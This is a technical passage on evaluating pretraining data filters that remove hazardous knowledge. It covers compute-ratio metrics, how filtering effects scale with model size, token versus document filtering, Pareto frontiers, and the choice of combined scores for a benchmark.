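4. Divide this by the step that the curve gives for the unfiltered model's own final loss.

A ratio of 0.9 means that the filtered model is as good as the baseline was after 90% of its training. If s₀ is small enough to ignore, the formula simplifies to

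compute ratio = (unfiltered loss / filtered loss)^(1/α)

The exponent α is usually small, so 1/α is large and a slight increase in loss corresponds to a substantial reduction in effective compute. Suppose the unfiltered loss is 3.00, the filtered loss is 3.03 and α is 0.05. The loss is only 1% higher, but the compute ratio is 0.82, so filtering is equivalent to losing 18% of the training compute. For text where α is 0.10, the same increase is equivalent to losing only 9%. This is why Roland and colleagues prefer the ratio when comparing domains.

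Noise grows in the same way. In an experiment with small models trained on children's stories, the filtered models had a compute ratio of 0.961 on the stories they were meant to keep, with a 90% interval of ±0.015 from three runs. The true interval is wider because this one leaves out uncertainty in the baseline. Showing that a filter reduced effective compute by 1% or 2% would take more than three runs.

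Researchers report the same quantity in three forms: a ratio, a compute penalty (1 minus the ratio) and a slowdown (1 divided by the ratio). Shilov and colleagues report biology compute penalties of 95% for the weak filter and 99% for selective gradient masking, which look almost equal but correspond to slowdowns of 20-fold and 100-fold. A penalty that rounds to 99% could correspond to a slowdown anywhere from about 67-fold to 200-fold. Penalties are easier to read for the small costs on benign text, and slowdowns are easier to read for the large effects on the target domain.

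The baseline curve can differ too. Roland and colleagues compare each filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size at an earlier point in training. Rathi and Radford compare it with unfiltered models of different sizes, each trained for about the most efficient length of time. A small model usually needs less compute to reach a poor loss than a large model stopped early, so Rathi and Radford's method should give a larger slowdown for the same gap. Their best-known result, a 7,000-fold slowdown from filtering individual tokens, therefore cannot be compared directly with a ratio from Roland and colleagues. By Rathi and Radford's method, filtering whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold in their largest model.

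### Filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues mainly tested an alternative to filtering called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive domain. Text from a domain always trains that domain's modules but only sometimes trains the rest of the model. The developer can later delete the modules to remove the model's knowledge of that domain, or keep them for users who need it. The researchers used models trained on filtered data as the standard for comparison.

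The training text was mostly educational web pages and code, with some general scientific papers. The four sensitive domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each made up about 0.25% of the text. At 800 million parameters, the filtered models had an average compute ratio of 0.99 on general text, and GRAM came close to them on general, retained and removed domains. Filtering needed a separate training run for each of five combinations of domains, while GRAM covered all five with a single run.

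The researchers then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the general text from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens. For the filtered model at each size, they kept virology in the training data and removed the other three domains. The filtered models' compute ratios on general text and virology stayed close to the baseline's. On the removed domains, the ratio fell as the models grew, so filtering became more effective relative to the baseline. GRAM followed the same pattern, except for an unexpectedly high result on virology at 5 billion parameters, which the researchers attribute to a change in their training procedure.

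The proposed explanation is that a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from other text. A larger model has already learned this, so more of its further improvement comes from facts specific to the subject. The experiment with children's stories fits this explanation. A filtered model with 26 million parameters had an average compute ratio of 0.78 on topics it had never trained on, because children's stories are similar to one another.

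Roland and colleagues point out that larger filtered models still do better on the removed domains than smaller filtered ones. The ratio falls because unfiltered models improve faster with size. A developer who wants to keep a model's hazardous knowledge below a fixed level therefore needs the absolute hazard score, since a large filtered model could exceed a limit that a small unfiltered one met.

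These results are encouraging about general capability, but they provide little evidence about collateral removal. Roland and colleagues sorted most of their text by source, such as a journal archive or a category of papers, and removed whole sources. No classifier mislabeled virology text, so the virology text they kept was intact. Their experiment measures the capability lost by removing a cleanly selected subset, less than 1% of the data. A filter that also removes part of an adjacent domain could reduce capability in that domain far more.

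The comparison was also imperfectly matched. Below 5 billion parameters, the baseline mixed general and specialist text within each training step, while the other models used one kind of text per step. When the researchers trained an unfiltered 200-million-parameter model on one kind of text per step, its compute ratio was 0.95 on general text and only 0.76 on the specialist domains. Some of the filtered models' apparent loss of capability at the smaller sizes may therefore have come from the order of the data. In tests of GRAM and another method, changing the order barely affected the removed domains, so the widening gap there is probably real. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

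### Why the same loss gap costs more in a larger model

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual form of a scaling law:

loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, and the floor is a loss that no amount of compute would get below. Each doubling of compute removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor. As that remainder shrinks, a doubling removes less and less in nats, and so a fixed gap in nats takes more and more compute to close. For small gaps, the share of compute that a gap is worth is roughly

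gap / (α × loss above the floor)

The next table works this out exactly for a gap of 0.02 nats on an invented curve with an α of 0.1.

| Training compute | Loss above the floor | Compute penalty for a 0.02-nat gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1.00 nats | 18% |
| About 1,000 units | 0.50 nats | 32% |
| About 1 million units | 0.25 nats | 54% |

If a developer measures a loss gap of 0.02 nats on a small model and the gap stays the same at full size, filtering will be equivalent to losing a much larger share of training compute than the small experiment suggested, and that share will come from a much larger budget. The compute ratio stays constant only if the gap shrinks in proportion to the loss above the irreducible floor. The stable ratios on general text in Roland and colleagues' experiment suggest that the gap did shrink this way.

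For the same reason, an equivalence margin fixed in nats becomes more lenient as models grow, as does a fixed perplexity score. On the invented curve, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a compute penalty of 60% at the smallest budget and 83% at the middle one, and few developers would consider either penalty mild.

### What small models can predict

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether results from small models predict results from large ones. Marosi and Antal withheld most of the training signal for particular skills, such as replying to check in chess or naming a country's capital. They compared models with the same loss on everything else, which separates the effect of the missing data from differences in general ability. Keeping only 10% of the examples of replying to check delayed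 the skill until the model's general loss had fallen a further 0.29 to 0.49 nats. This delay hardly changed between 9.7 million and 3 billion parameters. On web text, measurements from models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters predicted the delays of six skills at 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.058 nats.

For some skills, a simple formula describes the result:

filtered odds / unfiltered odds = (f + τ) / (1 + τ)

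The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The share of the skill's examples that remain is f, and τ measures how much the rest of the data teaches the skill, compared with the skill's own examples. In the chess models, τ fell from about 0.155 to about 0.0145 as they improved. The formula then gives these values for the filtered model's odds, as a share of the unfiltered model's:

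| Examples remaining | Weaker models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 22% | 11% |
| 50% | 57% | 51% |

For a position that the unfiltered model gets right 90% of the time, odds of 51% would mean an accuracy of 82%.

Marosi and Antal were interested in dangerous skills but withheld harmless ones, so the same arithmetic should apply to benign knowledge that a filter removes by mistake. The table suggests that removing half of the text on immunology would do about as much damage to a strong model as to a weak one. If a filter removes nearly all of it, the damage will grow as models improve, and a benchmark that trains only small models will understate it. A benchmark should therefore report the share of each adjacent field that the filter removed, as well as the test results. These predictions are an inference from chess, and the formula worked without fitting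 only for replies to check and for capitals. Its errors were considerably larger for six other skills.

Marosi and Antal also filtered a harmless subject, the programming language Rust, out of the pretraining data for a model of 7 billion parameters, leaving 3% of the documents about it. The filtered model's Rust functions compiled 18% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. This is a loss of 27 percentage points, or 60% of the unfiltered model's success rate.

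Even the ranking of filters can change with model size. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared 670 million tokens of raw web text with five quality-filtered versions of it. A model with 15 million parameters did worse on the raw text than on the four most loosely filtered versions, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the raw text than on any filtered version, given enough passes over the data. The larger models could learn something even from poor text, and filtering left them less text to learn from.

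Those filters removed between half and 98% of the tokens, while the safety filter of O'Brien and colleagues removed less than a tenth of the documents, so a reversal is less likely for safety filters. It is most plausible for a very strict filter that barely reduces small models' capabilities because they couldn't have learned much from the removed text. Scaling studies can miss such a reversal if they look only at overall results, and Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) note in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that researchers typically measure scaling laws on aggregate test sets.

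A frontier drawn from small models therefore describes only small models, and its label should give the number of parameters and training tokens. Results from different sizes should not share one frontier, because larger models tend to score higher on both hazardous and benign tests regardless of filtering. Chen and colleagues describe their models only as "medium" in size, which makes their 33% result hard to compare with others. Casper and colleagues find that model cards often leave out how much data the developer filtered and how much compute the filtering took.

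Organisers could use DataComp-LM's five scales to test whether a filter's effect changes with model size. They could train models with every filter at the two smallest scales and with only the most promising filters at a larger one, then publish a separate frontier for each scale. If a filter's compute ratio on an adjacent field falls from one scale to the next, they should not assume that it will stop falling at the size of a commercial model.

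## Dominance and the Pareto frontier

Two filters can be hard to rank, even at one model size with one hazard test and one benign test, because one may produce a safer model and the other a more capable one. Sometimes one model does better on both tests, and choosing between them doesn't require weighing safety against capability. The Pareto frontier is the set of benchmarked models that no other model in the benchmark beats on both tests.

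### When one model dominates another

A model dominates another if it is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one. This is the standard definition, given for example by Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, a survey and analysis of optimisation with many goals. If h is the hazard score (lower is safer) and c is the capability result (higher is better), then model A dominates model B when

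h(A) ≤ h(B) and c(A) ≥ c(B), with at least one of the two strict

The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model in the comparison dominates.

Shilov and colleagues, for example, trained models of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to keep the English and remove the Spanish, and deliberately mislabelled some of the Spanish text. Models trained with their selective gradient masking were better at English and worse at Spanish than models trained with an earlier version of the technique at every error rate they tried, so the new version dominated the earlier one. Compared with filtering, selective gradient masking removed more of the Spanish whenever some labels were wrong, but it also did more damage to the English. Neither method dominates the other, so a developer would have to decide how much English ability to give up for the extra removal.

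Being on the frontier is only weak evidence that a model is good. A model that guessed every answer at random would score about 25% on both a four-option hazard test and MMLU. It would usually be on the frontier, because no useful model has a lower hazard score. The frontier also depends on which models are compared. Adding a model can remove existing models from the frontier, but it can never return a dominated model to it.

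### Finding the frontier

With two axes, anyone can find the frontier from a list of models in three steps:

1. Sort the models from the lowest hazard score to the highest. If two models tie, put the more capable one first.
2. Put the first model on the frontier and write down its capability result.
3. Go down the list. If a model's capability result is higher than the best so far, add the model to the frontier and update the best. Otherwise the model is dominated, unless it exactly matches the last frontier model on both axes.

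With three or more axes, it is simplest to compare every pair. Twenty models make only 190 pairs.

The next table applies the procedure to O'Brien and colleagues' five models, using the cloze version of WMDP-Bio as the hazard score and MMLU as the capability result. Each model's name gives the pretraining filter, then the annealing filter.

| Model | Cloze | MMLU | Best MMLU before it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
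| Single / single (strong filter) | 24.44% | 43.21% | – | Frontier |
| Multi / single | 25.19% | 43.16% | 43.21% | Dominated |
| Multi / multi | 25.74% | 43.91% | 43.21% | Frontier |
| Single / multi (weak filter) | 26.77% | 44.82% | 43.91% | Frontier |
| None / none | 36.34% | 44.92% | 44.82% | Frontier |

Other pairs of axes give different frontiers for the same five models:

| Hazard score | Capability result | On the frontier | Dominated |
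|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of both WMDP-Bio versions | Mean of four benign tests | Strong, weak | Unfiltered, multi/single, multi/multi |
| Robust multiple choice | MMLU | Weak, unfiltered | Strong, multi/single, multi/multi |
| Cloze | MMLU | Strong, multi/multi, weak, unfiltered | Multi/single |

The unfiltered model, in the first row, is dominated, which is unusual because an unfiltered model is normally the most capable and so stays on the frontier. Its benign mean is 56.05%, compared with 57.88% for the weak filter, and nearly all of that gap comes from the weak filter's seven-point gain on LAMBADA. Without LAMBADA, the weak filter still dominates the unfiltered model, but its capability margin shrinks from 1.83 points to 0.12, and the multi/multi filter joins the frontier. When a filtered model dominates its own baseline, organisers should look for a cause like this before concluding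 that filtering improves a model.

Using MMLU as the only capability measure returns the unfiltered model to the frontier, since it has the highest MMLU score of the five models. Replacing the multiple-choice hazard test with the cloze test then adds the strong filter, which has the lowest cloze score but the third-lowest multiple-choice score.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude from the same results that every combination of filters has its strengths. This conclusion is hard to defend for multi/single, which is dominated under all three pairings. The weak filter is the only one on the frontier under all three pairings.

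### Gaps within sampling error

Many of these placements depend on a small number of questions. Multi/single drops out of the cloze frontier because the strong filter's model beat it by 0.75 points on the cloze test (about 8 of 1,076 questions) and 0.05 points on MMLU (about 7 of 14,042). The unfiltered model is on the frontier in the second and third pairings because of a lead of about 14 MMLU questions over the weak filter's model.

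The hazard tests are too short to rank the filters. The standard error of one model's score is about 1.6 points on the 868 robust multiple-choice questions and 1.3 points on the cloze test. Two typical models would have to differ by about 3.2 points on multiple choice or 2.6 on cloze for the difference to be significant. The four filtered models span only 2.8 points on multiple choice and 2.3 on cloze, so neither test distinguishes any two of them, although the threshold could be lower for these models because they share most of their training text. Both tests do distinguish the unfiltered model, which scores at least 6.2 points above every filtered model on multiple choice and 9.6 on cloze.

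Every filter therefore clearly reduced hazardous knowledge, but we can't tell which reduced it most. The weak filter's place on the Pareto frontier is the best supported, because its MMLU score is 0.9 to 1.7 points above those of the other filtered models, and the smallest significant difference on MMLU is about 0.8 points. However, that threshold doesn't account for variation between training runs.

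### The frontier of one method and the frontier of all entries

A filter with a threshold is really a family of filters. Moving the threshold and training a new model each time gives a curve, which is the frontier of that method once any dominated models are gone. Deep Ignorance contains a short curve of this kind, because EleutherAI also released a model with the multi/multi filter at a much higher threshold:

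| Classifier threshold | Cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| 0.5 (extra-weak filter) | 29.37% | 44.13% |
| 0.0105 (multi/multi) | 25.74% | 43.91% |

Each step down the table lowers both scores, so all three models are on the frontier of this method. But the extra-weak filter isn't on the frontier of all entries, because the weak filter, which uses the blocklist alone in pretraining, has a lower cloze score (26.77%) and a higher MMLU score (44.82%).

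A developer choosing a model to release needs the frontier of all entries, while a researcher comparing methods needs each method's curve, because comparing a single model from each can't separate the quality of the method from the strictness of its setting. One method's curve dominates another's when, for every model on the second curve, some model on the first dominates it.

Published charts with a hazard axis and a capability axis often look like threshold curves when they show something else:

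| What changes along the curve | Example | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The filter threshold | Rathi and Radford | How much capability each extra bit of safety costs |
| Progress through one training run | Shilov and colleagues | How the two losses fall together during training |
| The size of the model | Maiwald and colleagues | Whether the filter's effect grows in larger models |

Comparing training curves can give a different verdict from comparing finished models. Shilov and colleagues' curves for Wikipedia favour selective gradient masking over the weak filter, because masking gives a higher loss on biology at any given loss on benign text. But their finished models were trained for the same number of steps, and the masked model was worse than the weakly filtered one both at biology, as intended, and on the benign subjects, so neither dominates the other. A developer would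 have to pay for more training to get the advantage that the curves show.

### Token filtering against document filtering

In a February 2026 paper, Rathi and Radford ran the most informative threshold sweep so far, to test whether removing individual tokens does less damage to other capabilities than removing whole documents. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless proxy for the target domain and biology as the closest field whose knowledge they wanted to keep.

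They defined medicine broadly, as knowledge that could be useful in a clinic. This includes diagnosis, treatment, human physiology, immunology and virology, but not public health, psychology or the non-medical parts of biochemistry and genetics. Immunology is therefore part of the target here, although a biosecurity filter should spare it.

The token filter needed labels for individual tokens, and few such labels exist. Rathi and Radford produced them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. Running the autoencoder over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a classifier on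 top of a small language model that reads text in both directions. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.894 on web text.

There are two ways to filter a token, masking and removal. With masking, the model still reads the medical words as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces the words with a placeholder, so the model can't read them.

Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters with the token filter and the document filter, each at a series of thresholds chosen to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured the loss on medical papers, where higher is better for this purpose, and on biology preprints, where lower is better. Token filtering dominated document filtering, since the models trained with it had a lower loss on biology for the same loss on medicine.

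The likely reason is that medical text is scattered across documents, only about 23% of which contained no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical, so the filter removed as much benign text as medical text and left medical passages in the documents it kept. The document classifier's higher F1 score on its own task (0.941) didn't help, because even a correct decision on a mixed document either removes benign text or keeps medical text.

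Casper and colleagues call for filtering methods that expand the Pareto frontier of efficiency, precision and recall. Those axes measure the filter, and a filter that scores better need not produce a better model, as was the case with Anthropic's prompted classifier. Rathi and Radford's results are more encouraging. They set a range of classifiers to remove exactly 20% of tokens each and trained models on the filtered data. The more accurate classifiers generally produced models nearer to the frontier.

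The sweep has two weaknesses as evidence about filtering dangerous knowledge. First, hazardous biology is rarer in the corpus than medicine, and the advantage of token filtering could be larger or smaller for a rarer subject. Second, the sweep measures only loss, which Rathi and Radford acknowledge favours masking because masking acts directly on the loss for medical tokens. They therefore tested their largest models in other ways.

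### Questions and free answers at 1.8 billion parameters

On two medical entrance and licensing exams, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, the filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored close to guessing. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on MedQA-USMLE and the medical subjects of MMLU, as intended, and about as well on the benign subjects. The paper reports no noticeable degradation on the benign subjects, although according to its chart caption, token filtering slightly reduced biology scores. If filtering removes some benign text along with the medical text, it should cause a small loss in biology, the closest field to medicine, and none in law or engineering, as happened here.

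The gap was larger when models had to write their own answers to health questions. The token-filtered models were right about a tenth as often as the baseline, or as little as a twentieth according to the chart's caption. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Document filtering had a milder effect.

Rathi and Radford estimate that token removal caused a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medicine for their largest model, but this figure is uncertain. If compute grows with the square of model size, as it roughly does in their recipe, an unfiltered model with the same medical loss would have only about 22 million parameters. The smallest model they list in their main series has 61 million, so the estimate may extend the baseline's curve below the smallest model used to fit it. Document filtering caused only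 about a 30-fold slowdown, so the ranking of the two methods hardly depends on the exact figure.

At 1.8 billion parameters, each method has results at only one threshold, the one that gave its classifier the best F1 score. These results support the 521-million-parameter sweep, but they don't form a second frontier. A document filter at a stricter threshold would also have removed more medical knowledge, with an unknown loss of biology capability.

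### More axes leave fewer models dominated

Giving each test in a benchmark its own axis makes dominance less likely, because a model that beats another on even one axis can't be dominated by it. If scores are random and the m axes are independent, the chance that either of two models dominates the other is 1/2^(m−1), as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, since the dominant model must win on every axis. The table gives this chance and the average size of the frontier for such random models.

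| Axes | Chance that one of two models dominates | Frontier among 5 models | Frontier among 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 25% | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 4.1 | 11.0 |
| 6 | 3.1% | 4.7 | 16.5 |

*Pareto points in growing dimensions* (2026) estimates how many axes it takes to put almost every model on the frontier. For a large number n of random models, about 2 × log₂(n) axes leave only one dominated model on average. For 100 models, that is about 13 axes, far fewer than the 53 tests in DataComp-LM.

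Real scores aren't independent. Allmendinger and colleagues note that dominance is more common when axes rise and fall together, as benign tests often do, and rarer when they conflict, as safety and capability do. The Deep Ignorance results still look much like random scores. If the two hazard tests and four benign tests are six separate axes, none of the five models is dominated. Adding PIQA to cloze and MMLU is enough to keep multi/single from being dominated, because it beat the strong filter by 1.47 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physics that has little to do with biosecurity.

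Organisers should therefore choose two or three axes and announce them before anyone submits a model. One hazard score and one score from the adjacent ring would be a sensible minimum. The other scores belong in a table beside the chart.

Leaving out the subjects adjacent to the filtered one can change which methods are dominated. In the Wikipedia experiment of Shilov and colleagues, the strict filter dominates the weak filter if the axes are biology and unrelated subjects such as history. If the axes are biology and its neighbouring sciences, the weak filter is back on the frontier and gradient masking dominates the strict filter. With all three axes, no method is dominated, but the frontier shows the strict filter's damage to medicine and chemistry.

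### Points between two trained models

Charts often join frontier models with a straight line, which suggests that a developer could get any combination of scores along it, but nobody has trained the models between the points. On the line between the strong and weak filters, a cloze score of 25.74% corresponds to an MMLU score of about 44.1%. The multi/multi model has that cloze score and got 43.9% on MMLU. The two MMLU scores are close, but that was not guaranteed, and a new threshold might remove documents that matter a great deal for one test.

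A company that runs two models on its own servers could send each question to one of them at random. Its average scores would fall on the line between theirs, with no further training. This doesn't work for models with published weights, because anyone can download both and use the more hazardous one. Open-weight models are a main reason for filtering pretraining data, so a benchmark shouldn't count such mixtures.

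The frontier should be drawn as a staircase, with a visible dot for each trained model, so that it encloses only the combinations of capability and safety that some trained model matches or beats. Anyone who thinks a better compromise lies between two dots can train a model to test it.

### False frontier points

*Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (2023) distinguishes three errors that noise can cause. A model that belongs on the frontier may look dominated, a dominated model may look as if it belongs, and a person choosing from the frontier may pick the wrong model because its scores were better by chance. Multi/single might be an example of the first error, and the unfiltered model, with its lead of 14 questions, might be an example of the second. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement*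 (2021) notes that noisy measurements may not be enough to identify which tested designs are truly on the frontier.

The third error gets worse as a benchmark includes more filters, because the frontier favors filters that scored well by chance. If twenty filters were equally safe and their cloze scores varied as much as those of typical models, the luckiest would still appear about 1.7 points safer than the average. That is more than the gap between the strong and the multi/multi filters.

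Error bars on both axes are the simplest remedy. Organisers can also resample the test questions many times, recompute the frontier for each sample and report how often each model is on it. Judging by the typical error on MMLU, the unfiltered model would stay ahead of the weakly filtered model in only about 60% of samples. A chart could show the unfiltered model in a paler colour, which would be more honest than simply marking it as on or off the frontier. Resampling the questions doesn't cover differences between training runs, so organisers should also train the models on the frontier a second time with a new seed, and test them on a fresh set of questions if one exists.

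Under a stricter rule, a model would be dominated only if another beat it by more than the noise on both axes. With robust multiple choice and MMLU as the axes, this rule would eliminate none of the five models. That is a fair result, since a single run of each model gives little evidence about which ones are dominated.

### The cost of each threshold

Every point on a threshold curve requires a full training run, so researchers have mostly swept thresholds on small models. At the usual compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, training one of Rathi and Radford's 521-million-parameter models takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. One Deep Ignorance run took 3.14 × 10²², about a thousand times as much.

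Rathi and Radford's results suggest that a study would badly understate what filtering can do if it took the shortcut of starting every threshold's filtered run from the same partly trained, unfiltered model. When they left the first 40% of training unfiltered, filtering became about ten times less effective, measured by the compute slowdown on medicine.

The best threshold may also change with model size. In a second sweep, with models of up to 521 million parameters, removing more tokens brought the larger models closer to the frontier, although it also raised the loss on benign text. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a very strict filter removes nearly all of the target text and most of the benign text, but a large enough model can learn the benign subjects from the benign text that remains. A threshold chosen from a sweep on very small models could therefore be too lenient for the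 final model.

An entrant with enough compute to test thirty filtering thresholds has an unfair advantage over an entrant who can test only one, because each threshold is another chance to land on the frontier by luck. Every entry should therefore have the same number of thresholds, perhaps three. The organisers should set them as shares of tokens removed, such as 1%, 3% and 10%, because a score of 0.5 from one classifier isn't equivalent to 0.5 from another. At DataComp-LM's smallest scale, testing three thresholds for each of twenty entries would take about 1,560 GPU-hours, a tenth of what O'Brien and colleagues needed to train one model.

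## Single combined scores, capability floors and hypervolume

A Pareto frontier rules out some filters but usually leaves more than one to choose from. With cloze and MMLU as the axes, four of the five Deep Ignorance models are on the frontier. O'Brien and colleagues write that the best setup depends on how a developer balances removing hazardous knowledge against preserving general knowledge. Organisers who want to name a winner have to choose that balance for everyone. They can combine the results into one score, limit the capability loss and rank the remaining models by safety, or measure the area that a frontier covers.

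### The case for one number

A single score ranks every entry on a leaderboard, which makes progress easy to follow from year to year, whereas dominance gives only a partial order. Organisers could instead show tiers or let readers sort by any column. A strict order would be misleading for the Deep Ignorance filters, because the cloze test has too few questions to separate any two of them.

Supporters of a single score can also point out that a developer releases one model, and so has to trade safety against capability. A public formula makes that trade explicit. But a single formula applies the same trade to every developer, and developers want different ones. A company that publishes its weights can't recall them, so it might give up more capability for safety than a company that runs its model behind other safeguards.

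Selective reporting is a stronger argument for a single score. If a benchmark has many axes, each entrant can advertise the one on which it did best. Four of the five Deep Ignorance models, including the unfiltered one, come first on at least one of the six tests in the main results. Announcing a single score in advance prevents this, but announcing two or three axes in advance prevents most of it too. Choosing a score afterwards doesn't help, because entrants can pick a formula as selectively as they can pick a test.

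### Four formulas and two winners

Suppose that each model has a safety score s and a utility score u, both between 0 and 1, with higher being better. The common ways to combine them are:

weighted sum = a × s + (1 − a) × u

product = s × u

harmonic mean = 2 / (1/s + 1/u)

loss per gain = capability cost / fall in hazard score

In a weighted sum, a high score on one axis makes up for a low score on the other at a fixed rate set by the weight a. In a product, losing a tenth of either score lowers the result by a tenth. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores. The loss-per-gain ratio is the capability a developer gives up for each point of safety gained, so lower is better.

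The next table applies all four to the Deep Ignorance models, taking s as 1 minus the cloze score, u as the MMLU score and a as 0.5.

| Model | Weighted sum | Product | Harmonic mean | Loss per gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single / single (strong filter) | **0.594** | 0.326 | 0.550 | 0.144 |
| Multi / single | 0.590 | 0.323 | 0.547 | 0.158 |
| Multi / multi | 0.591 | 0.326 | 0.552 | 0.095 |
| Single / multi (weak filter) | 0.590 | **0.328** | **0.556** | **0.010** |
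| None / none | 0.543 | 0.286 | 0.527 | – |

The strong filter ranks first on the weighted sum and the weak filter ranks first on the other three, although all four use the same measurements. The margins are tiny.

The loss-per-gain ratio is the easiest of the four to explain and the worst for ranking. A filter that removed almost nothing, and so caused almost no capability loss, could rank above every serious filter. The ratio also fails when a filtered model outperforms its baseline. If two filters each improve capability by 1 point, and one lowers the hazard score by 2 points and the other by 10, their ratios are −0.5 and −0.1, so the less safe model gets the lower ratio. When the capability loss is small, noise dominates the ratio. The weak filter's ratio of 0.010 is based on an MMLU loss of 0.10 points. With the 0.96-point loss that the researchers measured before fine-tuning in their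 multiple-choice experiment, the ratio would be about 0.10, no better than multi/multi's.

### A frontier model that no weighted sum selects

Critics of weighted sums object that the weight hides a value judgement. It is easier to see the judgement when the formula uses the original units:

score = w × MMLU − cloze

Here w is the number of cloze points that one MMLU point is worth. Even setting w to 1 assumes that a point of general knowledge is as important as a point of hazardous knowledge, which nobody has shown. Converting both scores into money would still require choosing weights, in the form of a price per point for each.

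A defender can reply that anyone who picks a model accepts some exchange rate, so it is better to state it. That seems right, and organisers can also report which model scores highest at each rate, which is much more informative than a single ranking and takes no extra experiments. For the Deep Ignorance models, the strong filter scores highest when w is below about 1.45, the weak filter when w is between about 1.45 and 96, and the unfiltered model above that. A developer would have to value a point of MMLU at nearly a hundred points of cloze to prefer no filter.

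The multi/multi model never wins, even though it is on the frontier:

| Model | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 1.45 | Score at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | **18.77** | 38.21 | 61.98 |
| Multi / multi | 18.17 | 37.93 | 62.08 |
| Weak filter | 18.05 | **38.22** | **62.87** |
| Unfiltered | 8.58 | 28.79 | 53.50 |

No fixed exchange rate between MMLU and cloze points makes multi/multi the place to stop for a developer moving along the frontier from the strong filter to the weak one. Moving from the strong filter to multi/multi raises the cloze score by 1.30 points and MMLU by 0.70 points, or 0.54 MMLU points per cloze point. Moving from multi/multi to the weak filter raises the cloze score by another 1.03 points and MMLU by 0.91 points, or 0.88 MMLU points per cloze point. Anyone who accepts the first move at a fixed rate should also accept the second, because it gains more MMLU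 per cloze point.

On a chart with cloze on the horizontal axis and MMLU on the vertical, all points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line with a slope of 1/w. The model with the best score is the last one this line touches as it slides up and to the left. That model is always at a corner of the frontier's outer boundary, the shape a taut string would make around the models. Multi/multi lies inside this boundary, 0.20 MMLU points below the straight line from the strong filter to the weak one, so one of its neighbours scores higher whatever the weight.

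*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives the general result as two theorems. Any option that has the best weighted score, with a positive weight on every axis, is on the frontier. The reverse is guaranteed only if the frontier is convex, here meaning without dents. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) traces this limitation to work by Koski in 1985 and by Das and Dennis in 1997.

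How much this matters depends on whether the dent is real. Four fewer correct answers out of 1,076 on the cloze test would have put multi/multi beyond the line and given it the best combined score for some weights. A dent means that the models inside it are relatively poor compromises. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) notes that convex frontiers allow better compromises than concave ones. A developer whose preferences don't follow a fixed exchange rate could still sensibly choose multi/multi, for example because losing more than 1.5 MMLU points would make a product unusable.

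Organisers who want a formula that can reach every frontier model could use the weighted Chebyshev score, which depends only on a model's worst shortfall:

score = the larger of (cloze − best cloze) and v × (best MMLU − MMLU)

The lowest score is best. With v = 1, the strong filter scores 1.71, multi/multi 1.30 and the weak filter 2.33, so multi/multi ranks first, as it does for any v between about 0.8 and 2.3. *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023) uses this kind of score because it can recover the whole frontier, including the parts that weighted sums miss. The score still needs a weight, and choosing that weight is still a value judgement.

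### How scaling changes the winner

Before combining two tests, organisers usually rescale the scores so that they cover a similar range. DataComp-LM, for example, rescales the scores in its average so that random guessing gets 0. Rescaling changes how large a gain on one test must be to offset a given loss on the other, so it can change the ranking.

Organisers could plausibly scale the Deep Ignorance models' scores in three ways. They could leave the scores as they are. They could measure each result against chance, so that s is the share of the unfiltered model's above-chance hazard score that the filter removed (capped at 1) and u is the share of the unfiltered model's above-chance MMLU score that remains. Or they could rescale each axis so that the worst entrant gets 0 and the best gets 1.

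| Scaling | Strong filter, mean | Weak filter, mean | Strong filter, product | Weak filter, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **0.594** | 0.590 | 0.326 | **0.328** |
| Relative to chance | **0.957** | 0.919 | **0.914** | 0.840 |
| Worst to best entrant | 0.514 | **0.874** | 0.028 | **0.759** |

Scaling from worst to best is the riskiest of the three. The five models differ by only 1.76 points on MMLU but by 11.90 on cloze, so this scaling makes an MMLU point worth almost seven cloze points, a rate nobody chose. It also lets one entrant change the order of the others. Adding a model that scored only 36% on MMLU, with a cloze score inside the existing range, would widen the MMLU range and shrink the scaled MMLU gap between the two filters. The strong filter would then overtake the weak one on the mean.

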